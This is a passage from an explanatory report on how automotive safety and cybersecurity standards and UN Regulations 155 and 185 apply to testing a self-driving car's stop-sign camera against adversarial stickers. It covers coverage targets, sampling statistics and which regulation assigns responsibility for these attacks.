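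ISO/SAE 21434 also gives little help in deciding how many attacks to try. ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electronics, has integrity levels that determine how much verification a part needs. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* points out that the cybersecurity standard has no equivalent. An assessor who wants 500 stickers tested instead of 50 therefore can't cite a required level of effort.

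### Safety standards without attackers

ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a sign in low sunlight. It has one clause on known scenarios and another on unknown scenarios, and both include evaluating the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios (ISO, 2022). Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard's introduction gives test cases with "high coverage of relevant scenarios" as an example of a safety measure but does not specify a percentage.

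The ISO standard provides a kind of stopping rule. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres. It then chooses a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, to show that the car meets the criterion. ISO's examples don't give values for X or Y.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts one missed stop sign in 100,000 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, it would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a miss, according to the zero-failure formula. But if those approaches come from ordinary traffic, the result doesn't apply to signs that an attacker has altered.

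ISO 21448 covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, such as weather, other road users and "passive infrastructure", which presumably includes stop signs. It excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

Related standards differ in scope. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition of ISO 34502, excludes misuse and cybersecurity from its scenario-based testing method. It also covers only motorway-like roads, which rarely have stop signs. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, the British edition of ISO/TS 5083, outlines cybersecurity considerations.

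### The new rules for cars that drive themselves

Regulation 185 has passed its main vote but is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported the vote in June, and the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It won't apply if the stop-sign camera only assists a human driver.

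The manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", according to the paragraphs quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage. The manufacturer therefore chooses the list, the formula and the target.

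The assessor then judges whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and public roads are sufficient. The evidence must provide reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the limits of the ODD. Coverage can refer to both the scenarios tested and the driving skills the car demonstrated. These paragraphs give an assessor grounds to reject a safety case for insufficient coverage, although Foretellix has a commercial interest in emphasising them.

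The lack of a threshold is deliberate. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. In comments on a parallel global regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, warned of an "open-ended testing obligation with no defined threshold for completion."

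The objection is reasonable, because two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. But a fixed percentage wouldn't solve the problem unless regulators also fixed the list and the counting rule. The small database of stop-sign scenarios described earlier had 100% tag coverage when one recording per cell was enough, and 82.5% when each cell needed ten. If the threshold were 90%, the manufacturer could pass by choosing the easier rule.

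The coverage paragraphs may still change. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper from September 2026 that found requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The paper asks whether to keep, simplify or remove the assessment section, which contains several of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes. The agenda of the UN forum's November session included a guidance document on applying the rules.

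These scenarios don't clearly include attacks. The regulation distinguishes nominal, critical and failure situations. A failure is a fault in the car's own system, such as a broken sensor, while a critical situation requires prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe. A car approaching a stop sign with a sticker on it could be in a critical situation, but a manufacturer could cover all three categories without testing an attack. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the draft rules also require cybersecurity features, which the manufacturer would have to test separately.

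### Guidance on testing AI

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, lists neuron coverage and several variants among the possible measures for neural networks. A technical report doesn't set requirements, and Regulation 155 doesn't mention the internal states of a network. A manufacturer may therefore report neuron coverage, but an assessor has good reason to give it little weight, since studies have found little connection between neuron coverage and faults.

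Other documents on AI and automated driving also focus on the overall safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI to the existing road-vehicle safety standards. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for autonomous products but sets no pass/fail criteria for how safely they must perform.

Regulators may continue in this direction. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers have a management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid needing separate AI test procedures for each product. Under such a system, an assessor would examine how the manufacturer tests its networks, without expecting a particular coverage score.

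### Who has to deal with a sticker?

The table shows how ISO 21448 and Regulation 155 would probably apply to five problems with the stop-sign camera:

| Problem | ISO 21448 (safety) | Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow hides part of the sign | included, as an effect of the surroundings | not included |
| A music fan puts a band's sticker on the sign | probably included, as an effect of the surroundings | probably not included |
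| An attacker puts a computed sticker on the sign | excluded if it counts as a cybersecurity threat | not listed, but included if it counts as another relevant risk |
| An attacker points a laser at the camera | excluded | listed, as interference with sensors |
| Someone replaces the camera with an unauthorised one | excluded | listed, as physical manipulation |

The computed sticker is the hardest to assign to a regulation or standard. The manufacturer's security team could argue that Regulation 155 concerns "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that the sticker doesn't touch any component. The safety team could reply that the attack is deliberate and therefore outside ISO 21448. If the manufacturer accepted both arguments, neither team would test the sticker.

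The security team has the weaker argument. Regulation 155 defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual. Its annex includes manipulated sensor information, and a sticker with a computed pattern exploits a weakness in the car's neural network. Regulation 155 therefore covers these attacks, though only through its general clause on other relevant risks, and ISO/SAE 21434 provides a procedure for analysing them. An annex entry for altered signs and other objects would be clearer, because the authority must refuse approval if a manufacturer hasn't considered every entry.

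The two teams also need each other's results. If a sticker on the lower left corner of a sign makes the network fail, mud in the same place might too, because the network processes the image the same way whether or not someone altered the sign on purpose.

### What the manufacturer could claim

Suppose the stop-sign camera is part of a self-driving car, and the manufacturer applies for approval under both regulations. The manufacturer could make several statements that an assessor could check. It could state that it considered all 67 examples in the annex and tested every threat scenario with a risk value of 3 or more. If the car passed all 3,000 tests in the sampling plan described earlier, the manufacturer could also report the resulting 0.1% limit on the failure rate. For Regulation 185, it could give the share of its ODD list that the tests covered, along with the list, the counting rule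 and the target.

The assessor could reject a claim that the tests covered every possible attack, or that the 0.1% limit still held after a network update. They could also reject high coverage of ordinary traffic as evidence that the camera resists attacks.

A risk assessment that left out stickers would also be hard to defend. Researchers have published many sticker attacks, and some worked in the road tests by Wang and colleagues. The manufacturer could still rate the threat as low because most attacks in those tests failed, but it would have to explain why that result applied to its own car. Regulation 155 requires the authority to refuse approval if it doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle's cybersecurity.

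The assessor would have less support in deciding whether 3,000 tests were enough. One authority might accept them while another asked for 30,000, which would lower the limit to 0.01%. Under Regulation 155, authorities can study each other's approvals and take disagreements to a formal settlement procedure, but it contains no number that would resolve this disagreement.
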